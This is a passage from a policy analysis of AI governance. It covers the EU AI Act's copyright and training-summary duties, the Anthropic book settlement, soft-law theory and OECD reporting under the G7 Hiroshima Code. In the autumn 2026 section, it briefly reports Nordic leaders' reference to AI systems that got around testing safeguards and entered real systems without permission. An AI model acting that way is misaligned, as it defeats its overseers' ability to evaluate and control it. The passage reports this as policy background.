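If the company has endorsed the Hiroshima Code, she can write to it and cite action 11. The company can reply that it has appropriate safeguards without giving any details. The code gives her no right to know whether the company used the book, where it got a copy or what the safeguards are, or to demand that it remove the book or pay her. At most, she can say publicly that the company has ignored something it was encouraged to do.

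### The EU's two duties

The EU AI Act is binding and offers more than the voluntary codes. Two of its duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, are relevant here.

Each provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining (analysing large amounts of material by computer) if they have lawful access and the rights holder has not expressly reserved the right. The policy must therefore include a way to identify and respect these reservations, or opt-outs. If a novelist never opted out, a company that mined a lawful copy of her work may not have infringed her rights. The provider's duty to have a policy also does not entitle her to read it.

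The second duty is to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that providers must fill in. What she could learn from it depends on how the company obtained her book:

| Source of the copy | What the company must disclose | What the novelist learns |
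|---|---|---|
| A free public dataset | Its name and a link if it is "large"; otherwise a general description | Possibly enough to search the dataset herself |
| The company's own web crawling | The top 10% of domain names by amount of content (for small firms, 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower) | Perhaps a website, but not a title |
| A commercial licence | That it has such licences, and whether they cover text, images and so on | Very little, though her publisher may know more |
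| Another private dataset | Its name if publicly known; otherwise a general description | Usually only the type of content |
| Books the company scanned itself | A narrative description | That the company scanned books, but not which ones |

A dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type that the company used. Even a very large collection of books could fall below this threshold. For example, a company might use 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public text. At a typical 130,000 tokens per novel, a collection of 500,000 novels would come to 65 billion tokens, or 0.65% of the total. The company could describe the collection in general terms without naming it.

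The European Commission decided that a list of individual works would go beyond the "summary" that the Act requires. It recommends that companies tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular website, but companies may refuse. Its AI Office, which supervises these providers, checks whether a company has completed the form properly but does not investigate whether it used a specific work. So the novelist could complain about a missing summary, but the AI Office wouldn't find out whether her book was in the data.

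Many public summaries of training content were still missing in January 2026, when Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found four from smaller developers, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, and scored all five against up to 242 criteria. Apertus, a family of Swiss models, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness.

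Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. One question in effect asked whether the developer had trained on public datasets, and the answer in Phi-4's document was that "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". But a high score doesn't always mean that a summary is detailed. Bria AI's summary got an A for usefulness, but Blankvoort and colleagues note that Bria trained only on licensed data, about which a company has to disclose relatively little.

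The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market when it took effect. The AI Office could not enforce the duty until 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and has launched a complaint tool. The January findings therefore describe how companies behaved before anyone could penalise them, and may be out of date.

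### The copyright chapter of the EU code of practice

The EU code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet duties in the AI Act. The companies that sign its copyright chapter make five main promises:

1. They will write a copyright policy in a single document, keep it up to date and put someone in charge of it. (The code only encourages them to publish a summary.)
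2. Their web crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically, will not get around paywalls and will avoid sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent commercial infringers.
3. Their crawlers will obey machine-readable opt-outs, including robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers which pages to leave alone.
4. They will take proportionate technical measures to stop their models from reproducing protected training content unlawfully, and will prohibit infringing uses in their terms.
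5. They will name a contact for rights holders and deal with well-supported complaints diligently and within a reasonable time.

These promises are much firmer than action 11. Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code* shows that several, including the promise to avoid piracy sites, began as promises of "best" or "reasonable" efforts and became absolute during drafting.

These promises may still do little for the novelist. Her opt-out works best on a website she controls, but a complete copy of a novel is more likely to be on someone else's. The opt-out also fails against crawlers that ignore it, because robots.txt gives instructions but does not block access, as IAPP's *The EU AI Act and copyrights compliance* explains. The second and third promises concern crawling, so a company that downloaded a ready-made file of pirated books could argue that they didn't apply,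 though copyright law would still apply.

The complaints procedure is the most useful part for the novelist, because the company has promised to act on complaints. But a complaint must be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated", and she lacks the evidence. If she could get the model to reproduce several pages of her novel word for word, she would have a strong complaint about its output. If it only imitates her style, the company can handle her complaint diligently without saying whether it used the book.

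### What she can get from a court

Signing the chapter does not protect a company from a copyright claim, so the novelist can also sue. In the United States, the main question is fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent, depending on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

The largest settlement so far came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action that three authors began in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but refused to extend that protection to the pirated copies Anthropic kept in a central library. The parties then settled for $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Under Alsup's reasoning, the novelist would have no claim over training if the company had bought her book, but might have one if it had downloaded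 a pirated copy, so her case could depend on a purchase record that only the company has.

The settlement pays about $3,000 for each listed work, which the author may have to share with a publisher. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), that is four times the usual legal minimum of $750, though the maximum is $150,000. Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries. Rights holders give up only their claims over acquisition and copying up to 25 August 2025. They can still sue over what Anthropic's models produce, and owners of unlisted books keep all their claims.

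Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports claims for 440,490 of the 482,460 listed works, or 91.3%. That is unusually high, since by some estimates fewer than a tenth of those eligible take part in the average class action. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website in November, the first payments, about 70% of each award, should go out in the week of the 23rd.

The site also has a search page where the novelist can check whether her book is on the list of works. The list concerns Anthropic's pirated copies, and the Authors Guild records Anthropic's statement that it did not use either pirate library to train any commercially released language model. She could therefore receive $3,000 and still not know whether Claude, Anthropic's model, was trained on her book.

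The settlement closed the case without setting a precedent for other companies, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*. A second ruling from June 2025, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, favored Meta, but both judges decided only on the evidence before them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. In May 2025, the US Copyright Office had said that some training might be fair use and some might not.

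In the first appeals ruling on AI training, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit sided with the copyright owner. On 29 September 2026 it upheld a judgment against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search engine on its competitor Thomson Reuters' summaries of court opinions. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) notes that the system did not generate new content. The judges stressed this point, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

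Even so, Madigan (2026), writing for a group that represents copyright owners, argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the reasoning threatens companies that do build generative models. It may, especially where a model's output competes with the works it was trained on. But Third Circuit rulings do not bind the federal courts in California and New York, where authors and publishers have brought many of the major cases.

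*Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department told a New York court that AI training is fair use and a matter of national security. The judge does not have to accept this argument. Constantin contrasts the department's position with recital 106 of the EU AI Act, which says that a company offering a model in the EU should follow the copyright-policy duty wherever it trained the model. A recital explains a law's purpose but does not create a duty by itself, so it is uncertain how far the novelist could rely on it for copying done in the United States.

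A lawsuit would also help her get information. In American litigation each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and European courts can order an infringer to disclose some information. But she would need a plausible case to use either procedure, and the legal fees would probably exceed the award for a single $3,000 book, so in practice she would need to sue jointly with other authors.

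### Secrecy and its critics

Developers have a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret. The choice and mixture of training data affect how good a model is, and a competitor could copy a published recipe. The European Commission accepted much of this argument. A company need not reveal its exact mix, and it reports the amount of text only as one of three broad ranges, the middle one running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

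Some also argue that training is the wrong place to protect authors. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, points out that copyright still applies to what a model generates even where the law allows free use of works in training. Biga prefers the EU's opt-out to a system in which companies need a licence for every work, or in which courts presume that a company used a work unless the company proves otherwise. Biga argues that both alternatives would be major barriers to AI development, but acknowledges that any rule involves a trade-off, because easier access to data leaves less for the people who own it.

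Rights holders reply that output is only part of the problem. A model could learn a lot from a novel and compete with its author without repeating a paragraph. An opt-out also does little for someone who can't tell whether companies respect it. IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025) quotes a statement that it is essential for the summary form to allow "effective exercise and enforcement of copyright". The presumption that Biga opposes has a similar rationale, since it puts the burden of proof on the side that has the records.

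Developers have a strong case for keeping secret the full details of how they combine and filter their training data, but a much weaker one for withholding a yes-or-no answer about a single book. The settlement website already gives such answers for 482,460 works without revealing those details about Anthropic's data. A search tool for a whole training set would be harder to build, since a novel may appear in fragments or under the wrong title, but it could at least find complete copies.

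A more likely reason for developers to resist is that each "yes" could become evidence in a lawsuit. At the legal maximum of $150,000 per work, damages for the works on the Anthropic list would have been about $72 billion, or 48 times the settlement. A court probably wouldn't award that much, but the risk is large enough that few companies will answer the novelist voluntarily.

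## Why governments and companies choose codes without legal force

A binding rule would have served the novelist better than action 11 does, and the customer harmed by the skipped test better than action 1 does. The EU was already negotiating binding rules in 2023, and the other G7 governments could have proposed their own. Instead, the G7 agreed on a text that nobody can enforce. Pressure from companies may partly explain this choice, but long before anyone tried to regulate AI, scholars of international relations had worked out why states often prefer weaker rules.

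### Hard and soft law as a matter of degree

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, describe hard law as precise, legally binding obligations that a third party has the authority to apply. Law becomes softer as any of these three features weakens:

- obligation, or how strongly the rules bind those who accept them;
- precision, or how clearly the rules define the conduct they require;
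- delegation, or how much authority a court, regulator or other third party has to interpret the rules and settle disputes.

Legal force, precision and the delegation of interpretation to a third party can vary independently. The international standard for paper sizes is precise to the millimetre but not binding. Many binding laws require only "reasonable" care and let judges decide what that means. "Soft law" therefore covers a wide range of documents, which can be soft in different ways.

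| | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Code | Very low: voluntary guidance, mostly worded with "should" | Low, though higher on protecting model weights | Almost none: the OECD collects companies' answers but has no power to rule on them |
| Seoul commitments | Low: public promises, many of them worded with "will" | Middling: definite steps, but each company sets its own thresholds | None |
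| Joint Commitment | Low: "morally binding" | Low as signed, higher since the December deadlines | Slight: outside auditors, whom the companies hire |
| EU AI Act | High | Uneven, with much of the detail in templates and a code of practice | High: the AI Office and the courts |

The Hiroshima Code is soft on obligation, precision and delegation, but the G7 could have made it harder on one of these without changing the others. The redrafted testing clause, with its 20 working days for an independent laboratory, would have greatly increased precision without increasing obligation. The voluntary codes differ most from the EU AI Act on delegation. Governments and companies also tend to resist delegation most, since they cannot be sure how someone else will use the authority.

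### What governments gain

The most obvious advantage of a voluntary code is speed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect a year later. The G7 produced the Hiroshima Code in little more than five months and published it less than a year after ChatGPT's release. A treaty negotiated at the usual pace might still lack some signatures, and it would also have needed ratification, which in the United States requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

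Governments also knew very little about what they were regulating. A rule that seems sensible today may turn out to be useless or harmful in three years, and the more binding it is, the more work it takes to remove. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, argue that states choose soft law partly for this reason. It lets one state or a group of states update everyone's expectations when circumstances change, without a formal renegotiation. The G7 is a fairly good example of such a group. It wrote the code, and the dozens of countries in the Friends Group then backed it without having helped write it.

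A voluntary text also made it easier for the EU and the United States to agree, because they had chosen such different approaches at home. A binding text would have either forced one of them to change course or been so empty that both could sign it. Companies that operate in many countries gain something too, because a shared list gives them one starting point even where national laws differ. The Norwegian government's *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process*, a speech mainly about AI-enabled fraud, accepts that companies' complaints about fragmented national requirements are genuine.

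The last advantage of soft law is that leaving or breaking it has milder consequences. This is a defect for the novelist, but Guzman and Meyer point out that punishment between states is wasteful. When a court orders one company to pay another, the winner receives the loser's money. When a state faces retaliation or loses its reputation for keeping its word, nobody else gains as much as it loses. If states expect some breaches whatever they sign, they may prefer milder consequences.

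Suppose, using invented numbers, that under a soft agreement there would be four breaches in ten years, and that in each breach the violator would lose 5 and the other parties 3. The total loss is 4 × (5 + 3) = 32. Under a hard agreement there would be only two breaches, but the violator would lose 15 each time, so the total is 2 × (15 + 3) = 36. The hard agreement halves the number of breaches but still leaves the group worse off (ignoring whatever the violators gain by cheating). If each breach instead harmed the other parties by 8, the total loss would be 52 under the soft agreement and 46 under the hard one. In this example, the states should choose the hard agreement if each breach harms the other parties by more than 5.

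The G7's own list of AI risks includes biological weapons and failures that could affect an entire city. If those risks are real, the harm from a breach would be very large, and Guzman and Meyer's argument from wasteful punishment favours hard law. The argument also doesn't fit the code very well, because the G7 governments agreed among themselves about how companies should behave, and a fine on a company goes to the public treasury, so it isn't wasted in the same way. The argument may help explain why the G7 didn't write a treaty, but it is much less useful for explaining why a government wouldn't legislate at home.

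The G7 presented its code as a stopgap until governments had "more enduring" rules. Soft law can work this way, as a trial period in which governments see which rules are practical before making them binding. It can also delay binding rules, because a minister under pressure to act can point to the voluntary code. Both have happened since 2023. The EU finished its binding Act, and the United States turned to another voluntary document in September 2026.

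### Why a company might comply

Voluntary codes attract companies because signing one costs less than obeying a law. It is harder to explain why a company would then follow the code, but there are four common answers.

1. A company caught breaking a public promise looks dishonest, and journalists, employees and investors may remember it.
2. Business customers want suppliers they can trust, particularly banks and hospitals with regulators of their own. A company that tests its models thoroughly may win contracts that a careless rival loses.
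3. Companies may fear that governments will pass a stricter law if the voluntary approach visibly fails.
4. Sometimes companies simply benefit from doing the same thing as everyone else.

The fourth reason is coordination, which Guzman and Meyer consider the least significant of their explanations for soft law. Drivers keep to one side of the road mostly because other drivers do, and they would do so even if the police never fined anyone. Some parts of the Hiroshima Code are similar. If developers all label AI-made images in the same technical format, every label becomes more useful, and no developer gains much by inventing its own. An agreed testing practice doesn't sustain itself in this way, because a company that skips a test while its competitors run theirs gets to market sooner.

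### A simple inequality

These motives can be put into one line. Let c be the cost of complying with a promise, b the private benefit of complying, p the chance that a breach comes to light, and R the loss the company suffers if it does. A company that cares only about its own profit complies if

c ≤ b + p × R

In this example with invented numbers, the company is deciding whether to run the test it promised. The test would cost $10 million, including the cost of delay, and would bring the company a benefit of $2 million by catching some faults that would have annoyed customers. If outsiders learned that the company had skipped the test, it would lose $40 million in contracts and goodwill.

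| Situation | Right-hand side | What the company does (c = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of exposure | 2 + 0.1 × 40 = 6 | Skips the test |
| 25% chance of exposure | 2 + 0.25 × 40 = 12 | Runs the test |
| 10% chance of exposure, plus a 5% chance of a fine of 100 | 2 + 4 + 5 = 11 | Runs the test |

The company switches from skipping the test to running it when the chance of exposure rises from 10% to 20%. Its character, the wording of its promise and the danger of its model are the same in the first two rows. In the third row the chance of exposure is back at 10%, but the company still runs the test because a small chance of a large fine adds 5 to the expected cost of skipping it. For exposure alone to add that much, p would have to rise from 10% to 22.5%.

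Verification raises p, and so does replacing qualifiers such as "as appropriate" with precise wording.

A law can also lower c. Suppose 7 of the 10 comes from losing ground to competitors during testing. If every competitor has to run the same test, most of that loss disappears and c falls to about 3. The company will then comply even with a 10% chance of exposure and no fine. This may be one reason some developers ask for regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a plan for it in July 2026. The three agreed on independent testing and a US-led body, but not on Washington's role. A less generous explanation is that large companies can afford tests that would ruin a small competitor. The inequality is consistent with either motive, and both may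 be at work.

The inequality's biggest omission is the harm to other people. If the untested model injures a customer or helps someone build a weapon, the damage counts only so far as it hurts the company's reputation or leads a court to hold the company liable. The codes contain no rules on liability, so they do not shift any of the damage onto the company. A company can therefore rationally skip a test that everyone else would want it to run.

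The reputational damage from breaking a promise (R) also varies. A company that breaks a promise its competitors keep will stand out, but if they all break it, customers have no better alternative and the public soon loses interest. The company also has some control over the chance of being caught (p), since it decides what to publish and which outsiders to give access to. People within a company have different motives too. Safety staff may run a test because they believe in it, or resign in public protest if they aren't allowed to, while a manager with a launch date to meet may never think about R.

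Another problem with b is that many of the rewards of a voluntary code come from signing it, such as the press release, the photograph with ministers and perhaps a delay in legislation. A company keeps these whether or not it complies, as long as nobody finds out, so they should count only in its decision to sign. A code with a low p should therefore attract two kinds of company, those that already do what it requires and those that want the credit without doing the work.

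### Evidence from chemicals

The chemical industry tried something similar decades earlier. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public trust in chemical companies collapsed. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's American trade association, responded with Responsible Care, a programme in which members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. Members had to take part, but for years no outsider checked whether they followed the codes, and the association did not punish those that fell short.

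In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, over roughly a decade. They adjusted for how dangerous each chemical was. Members improved more slowly than non-members, which suggests that public promises and peer pressure were not enough. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

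We would expect this from the inequality when p is low. It doesn't prove that the programme made pollution worse. Companies chose whether to join the association, and those that did may have differed from the rest in ways the data didn't capture. They might have improved even more slowly without the programme. But the finding gives reason to doubt that a public promise and respectable peers are enough to make companies improve. The association seems to have reached a similar conclusion, since it later required outside auditors to certify members' management systems.

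A breach by a leading AI developer may be more likely to come out than one at any of several thousand chemical plants, because there are only a few such developers and reporters and researchers watch them closely. But King and Lenox could do their study only because American law already required plants to report their toxic releases, which gave them a measure of performance that didn't depend on the voluntary programme. AI has no comparable inventory, although outside researchers have begun to score companies against their promises.

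Most AI codes have not tried to add sanctions. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University compiled a database of 634 soft-law programmes for AI from 2001 to 2019, including principles, standards and professional guidelines. Only about 30% of them publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. That figure overstates outside enforcement, because it includes measures that an organisation applies to itself, such as an internal ethics committee. The database ends before the Hiroshima Code, but the code would belong with the other 70% if the G7 had not later added the OECD questionnaire.

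### The argument of autumn 2026

By September 2026 several governments had decided that voluntary promises weren't enough. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026). Governments already license arms makers and buy most of what they produce, and they lack that leverage over AI developers, which if anything strengthens his argument.

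On 21 September Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a short appeal. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the leaders refer to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real systems without permission. They want three things:

- companies should develop safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give evaluators enough access to assess the risks;
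- governments should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents;
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The appeal appeared with 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission. Supporters outside Europe include Australia, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. But neither the United States nor China, where most of the leading developers are based, had signed at launch. Of the G7's national governments, only Canada's and Germany's had signed by then.

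The United States, by contrast, saw no need for global controls, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), which also reports that China was not opposed to international oversight within the UN. Eight days after the Nordic appeal, six American companies signed the Joint Commitment at the White House. In *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), allied leaders described the United States as reluctant to address the risks of a technology that was driving its growth. Støre said in the same article that he had heard President Trump say that only beating China mattered. This is a critic's account of the American position, and there is a better argument for that position.

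The case rests on much the same advantages that Abbott and Snidal list for soft law in general. Nobody yet knows exactly which controls work, and the companies know more about their models than any legislature does. A voluntary agreement can also be reached quickly. The six companies went from a one-page statement in September to dated promises in December, much faster than Congress could have passed a bill. International controls would fall mainly on American companies, while giving a say to countries that have no leading developer and bear little of the burden. If China stayed outside or cheated, the controls would slow only those who obeyed them.

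Støre and Stubb's supporters can answer that speed is worth little if outsiders can't tell whether companies have kept their promises. Under the Joint Commitment, the company hires its own auditor, who reports the findings to the company's board. This may raise b in the inequality, since managers learn about problems earlier, but it doesn't raise p very much. The competition that Washington worries about also raises c, so self-regulation is weakest when the race is closest.

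The two sides are closer on substance than the headlines suggest, since both want someone independent to evaluate models. The Nordic appeal is itself soft law because it binds none of its signatories. It uses "mandatory" to describe a feature of protocols that companies are to develop, but the leaders did not say who would make the testing compulsory. A company could argue that it had met this point by making tests compulsory for its own staff. The two sides disagree mainly about whether to give any authority outside the company, and perhaps outside the United States, the power to check and to object.

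The G7 includes both camps, and its ministers avoided choosing between them. In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he was talking to counterparts about a new safety organisation (BNN Bloomberg, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). The G7's digital and technology ministers met online on 20 October and the meeting produced a chair's statement, in which the host country, here France, sums up the discussion (春夏冬, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, 2026).

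The statement covers misuse by criminals and the danger that people lose control of a model. It also records that ministers discussed measures for every stage of development, including before release. But the work is to go through existing bodies, in voluntary cooperation with developers and independent experts. Those bodies include standards organisations, an international network of evaluation institutes and the OECD reporting framework for the Hiroshima Code. The statement mentions a dedicated high-level group only as an option.

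Three years after the G7 called the code a stopgap, its ministers were still building on it. 春夏冬 points out that this suits Japan, which can develop a framework it already helps to run, whereas a new institution would start a contest over design and leadership. In practice, soft law acquires websites, questionnaires and officials who would rather improve it than replace it, which makes it harder to abandon than it is supposed to be.

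France went further in its own forum. On 9 November six states and ten companies signed a declaration supporting a "Paris call". The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the states as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI. The signatories committed to comply strictly with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, under those authorities' oversight.

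The Paris signatories made an unusual voluntary promise to accept supervision. The promise commits a company to very little where no authority has set standards, but where an authority has set demanding ones, the company has publicly given up the argument that nobody should supervise it. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed the Joint Commitment less than six weeks earlier, so at least two leading developers either see no contradiction between the American and European approaches or thought endorsing both would demand little of them. The Paris signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, so that outsiders could compare results across companies.

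## How companies report to the OECD under the Hiroshima Code

The G7 tried a standard reporting format well before the Paris signatories promised one. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, its ministers committed to finding ways to monitor how organisations apply the Hiroshima Code. They gave the job to the OECD, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), published by the British government. Twenty organisations in 10 countries tested a draft of the OECD's questionnaire, known as the OECD reporting framework, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The OECD opened the finished version on 7 February 2025.

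### From the form to the website

Companies that build AI models can report to the OECD, and so can deployers, the organisations that put AI systems to use. They must come from an OECD member country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI, or another country that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process) that this rule excludes organisations from as many as 13 countries in the Friends Group, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

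The first version of the questionnaire, OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions under seven themes:

| Theme | Questions | Example of what the OECD asked |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risks | 8 | How the organisation tests whether a system is fit to leave development |
| Managing risks and information security | 8 | How it protects unreleased model weights |
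| Transparency | 5 | Whether it gives information on the sources of its training data |
| Governance and incidents | 8 | How it trains staff in its risk policies |
| Content authentication | 2 | Whether it uses watermarks or labels |
| Safety research and investment | 4 | How it invests in research on safety and bias |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Whether it supports digital literacy |

Several of the 39 questions have multiple parts. The question on information security has five, and another covers risk metrics, channels for reporting incidents and rewards for reporting them. Only one question, on whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks, had a yes-or-no field. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all answered "yes", which gives readers almost no information.

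Under the first theme, the company that skipped its test writes that it tests every model before release. At the end of the form, it ticks a box to confirm that its answers are accurate and truthful to the best of its knowledge.

According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check each submission to confirm that the organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". A report containing a false claim about testing could pass all three checks, and the OECD would then publish it in full.

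The OECD doesn't check whether organisations' answers are true. It can ask an organisation for supporting information, which it won't publish, but it doesn't promise to check the answers against that information. In the disclaimer above its current list of reports, the OECD says it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations send in.

An organisation that commits to the code and files a report is also listed under the "HAIP Brand", with its name and logo on the OECD's website. The OECD states that the listing does not endorse the organisation's practices or systems or certify that it complies with the code, but salespeople may well omit this when they show customers the logo.

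The OECD may remove an organisation from the brand page for filing nothing for over a year, ignoring a request for more information, giving inaccurate answers, or acting in a way that is "not in line with its submission". The company in the example would qualify on the last two grounds. Removal is the nearest thing to a penalty in the Hiroshima process, but it is a mild one, and someone else would have to discover the skipped test first, such as a journalist or a former employee. The OECD also keeps the right to do nothing. On 30 November 2026 its list of reports still included ones from SoftBank, Preferred Networks and AI21 that were more than 19 months old, with nothing newer from any of them. (The brand page may be stricter than the list.)

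The OECD can get companies to make specific statements under their own names and on a known date, which other people can then try to disprove. The more specific the statements are, the more useful this is. The OECD probably cannot do much more with its present powers, because it cannot demand a company's test logs or question its engineers.

### Two answers to one question

In April 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both answered the question about how they test whether a system is ready to leave development. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has one of the stronger answers. OpenAI wrote that "before launching GPT-4o we worked with more than 100 external red teamers", and that they came from 29 countries, spoke 45 languages and had access to versions of the model for several months. It also named outside testers of its models, including the American and British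 government institutes and two independent laboratories, METR and Apollo.

An outsider could check much of this, for instance by asking METR what access it had. But OpenAI chose the example, and GPT-4o was almost a year old by then. In its answer, OpenAI doesn't mention any release it delayed because of a test or say whether every model gets the same treatment.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers one question with "Please see the 'Internal and External Risk Assessments' section of our Transparency Hub" and directions for finding it. The hub is Anthropic's own website, and most of the report's other answers also consist of directions to it.

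Referring the OECD to the hub is evasive. Anthropic can rewrite the hub at any time, so someone who opens the report a year later can't tell what the company was telling the G7 in April 2025. The hub may well describe the tests in detail, though, and a company that already publishes this material has some excuse for not copying it out 39 times.

Some companies used their reports to state definite policies. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists three abilities that the company tracks as high-risk: significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, significant help with destructive cyberattacks, and advanced autonomy. Microsoft wrote that if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce, "we will pause development and deployment" until it could. It had made much the same promise at Seoul, but critics can now also cite its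 report on the G7's code.

### Three studies of the first reports

The OECD published the first 19 reports in spring 2025. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* lists filers ranging from Google and Microsoft to Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. A twentieth report followed in late May, and the total reached 24 by late November. Infosys, an Indian IT company, filed the 25th in December, and the OECD published no more before it replaced the questionnaire in May 2026.

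The OECD's analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), compared 20 submissions theme by theme. According to the OECD's summary, larger technology firms paid more attention to society-wide risks and had more advanced ways of evaluating them. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Several participants said the exercise had been useful internally because their technical, legal and executive staff had to work out who was responsible for what.

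When the OECD (2025) announced the study, it said that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". This overstates the evidence, because the study describes only what companies wrote about themselves.

Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participating organisations, mostly Japanese companies but also four American ones, and then held a consultation meeting. According to Bogen and colleagues, the researchers found that organisations had taken part for different reasons. Participants told the OECD the same. Some wanted to show governments that they supported international norms, while others were preparing for regulation or reassuring clients. Both studies drew only on organisations that had chosen to file, so neither can show why others did not.

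Bogen and colleagues wrote a broader study for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two American research organisations. The team read all 24 reports then available, surveyed people who work on AI and interviewed some of those who had designed or used the framework. The survey drew 110 responses, including some from people who had never heard of the framework. The team recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so they are not a representative sample, and researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. The study is fairly critical, even though Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings and one of the study's ten authors has since taken a job at Amazon's cloud business.

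The reports ran from 9 pages to 60, and half were 17 pages or shorter. Bogen and colleagues list Microsoft's at 60 pages, OpenAI's at 30, the Korean school's at 14 and Anthropic's at 10. Length is a poor guide to substance, however. The second-longest report, at 43 pages, came from TELUS Digital, a Canadian IT services company that marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

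Comparing the reports is difficult even where they are detailed. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with information on particular models, and one concentrated on specific models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers. A bank choosing between two suppliers might have to compare one company's general policy with another's account of a single model. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, attributed the wide variation partly to the unstructured form.

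One problem was that nobody had settled who the reports were for. A business customer wants to know a system's limits and how the supplier deals with faults, while a researcher would rather see test results, but many companies wrote without a particular reader in mind. About half of the potential readers in the survey had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. Bogen and colleagues suggest that each organisation say which readers it has in mind, and perhaps provide a plain summary with a technical annex.

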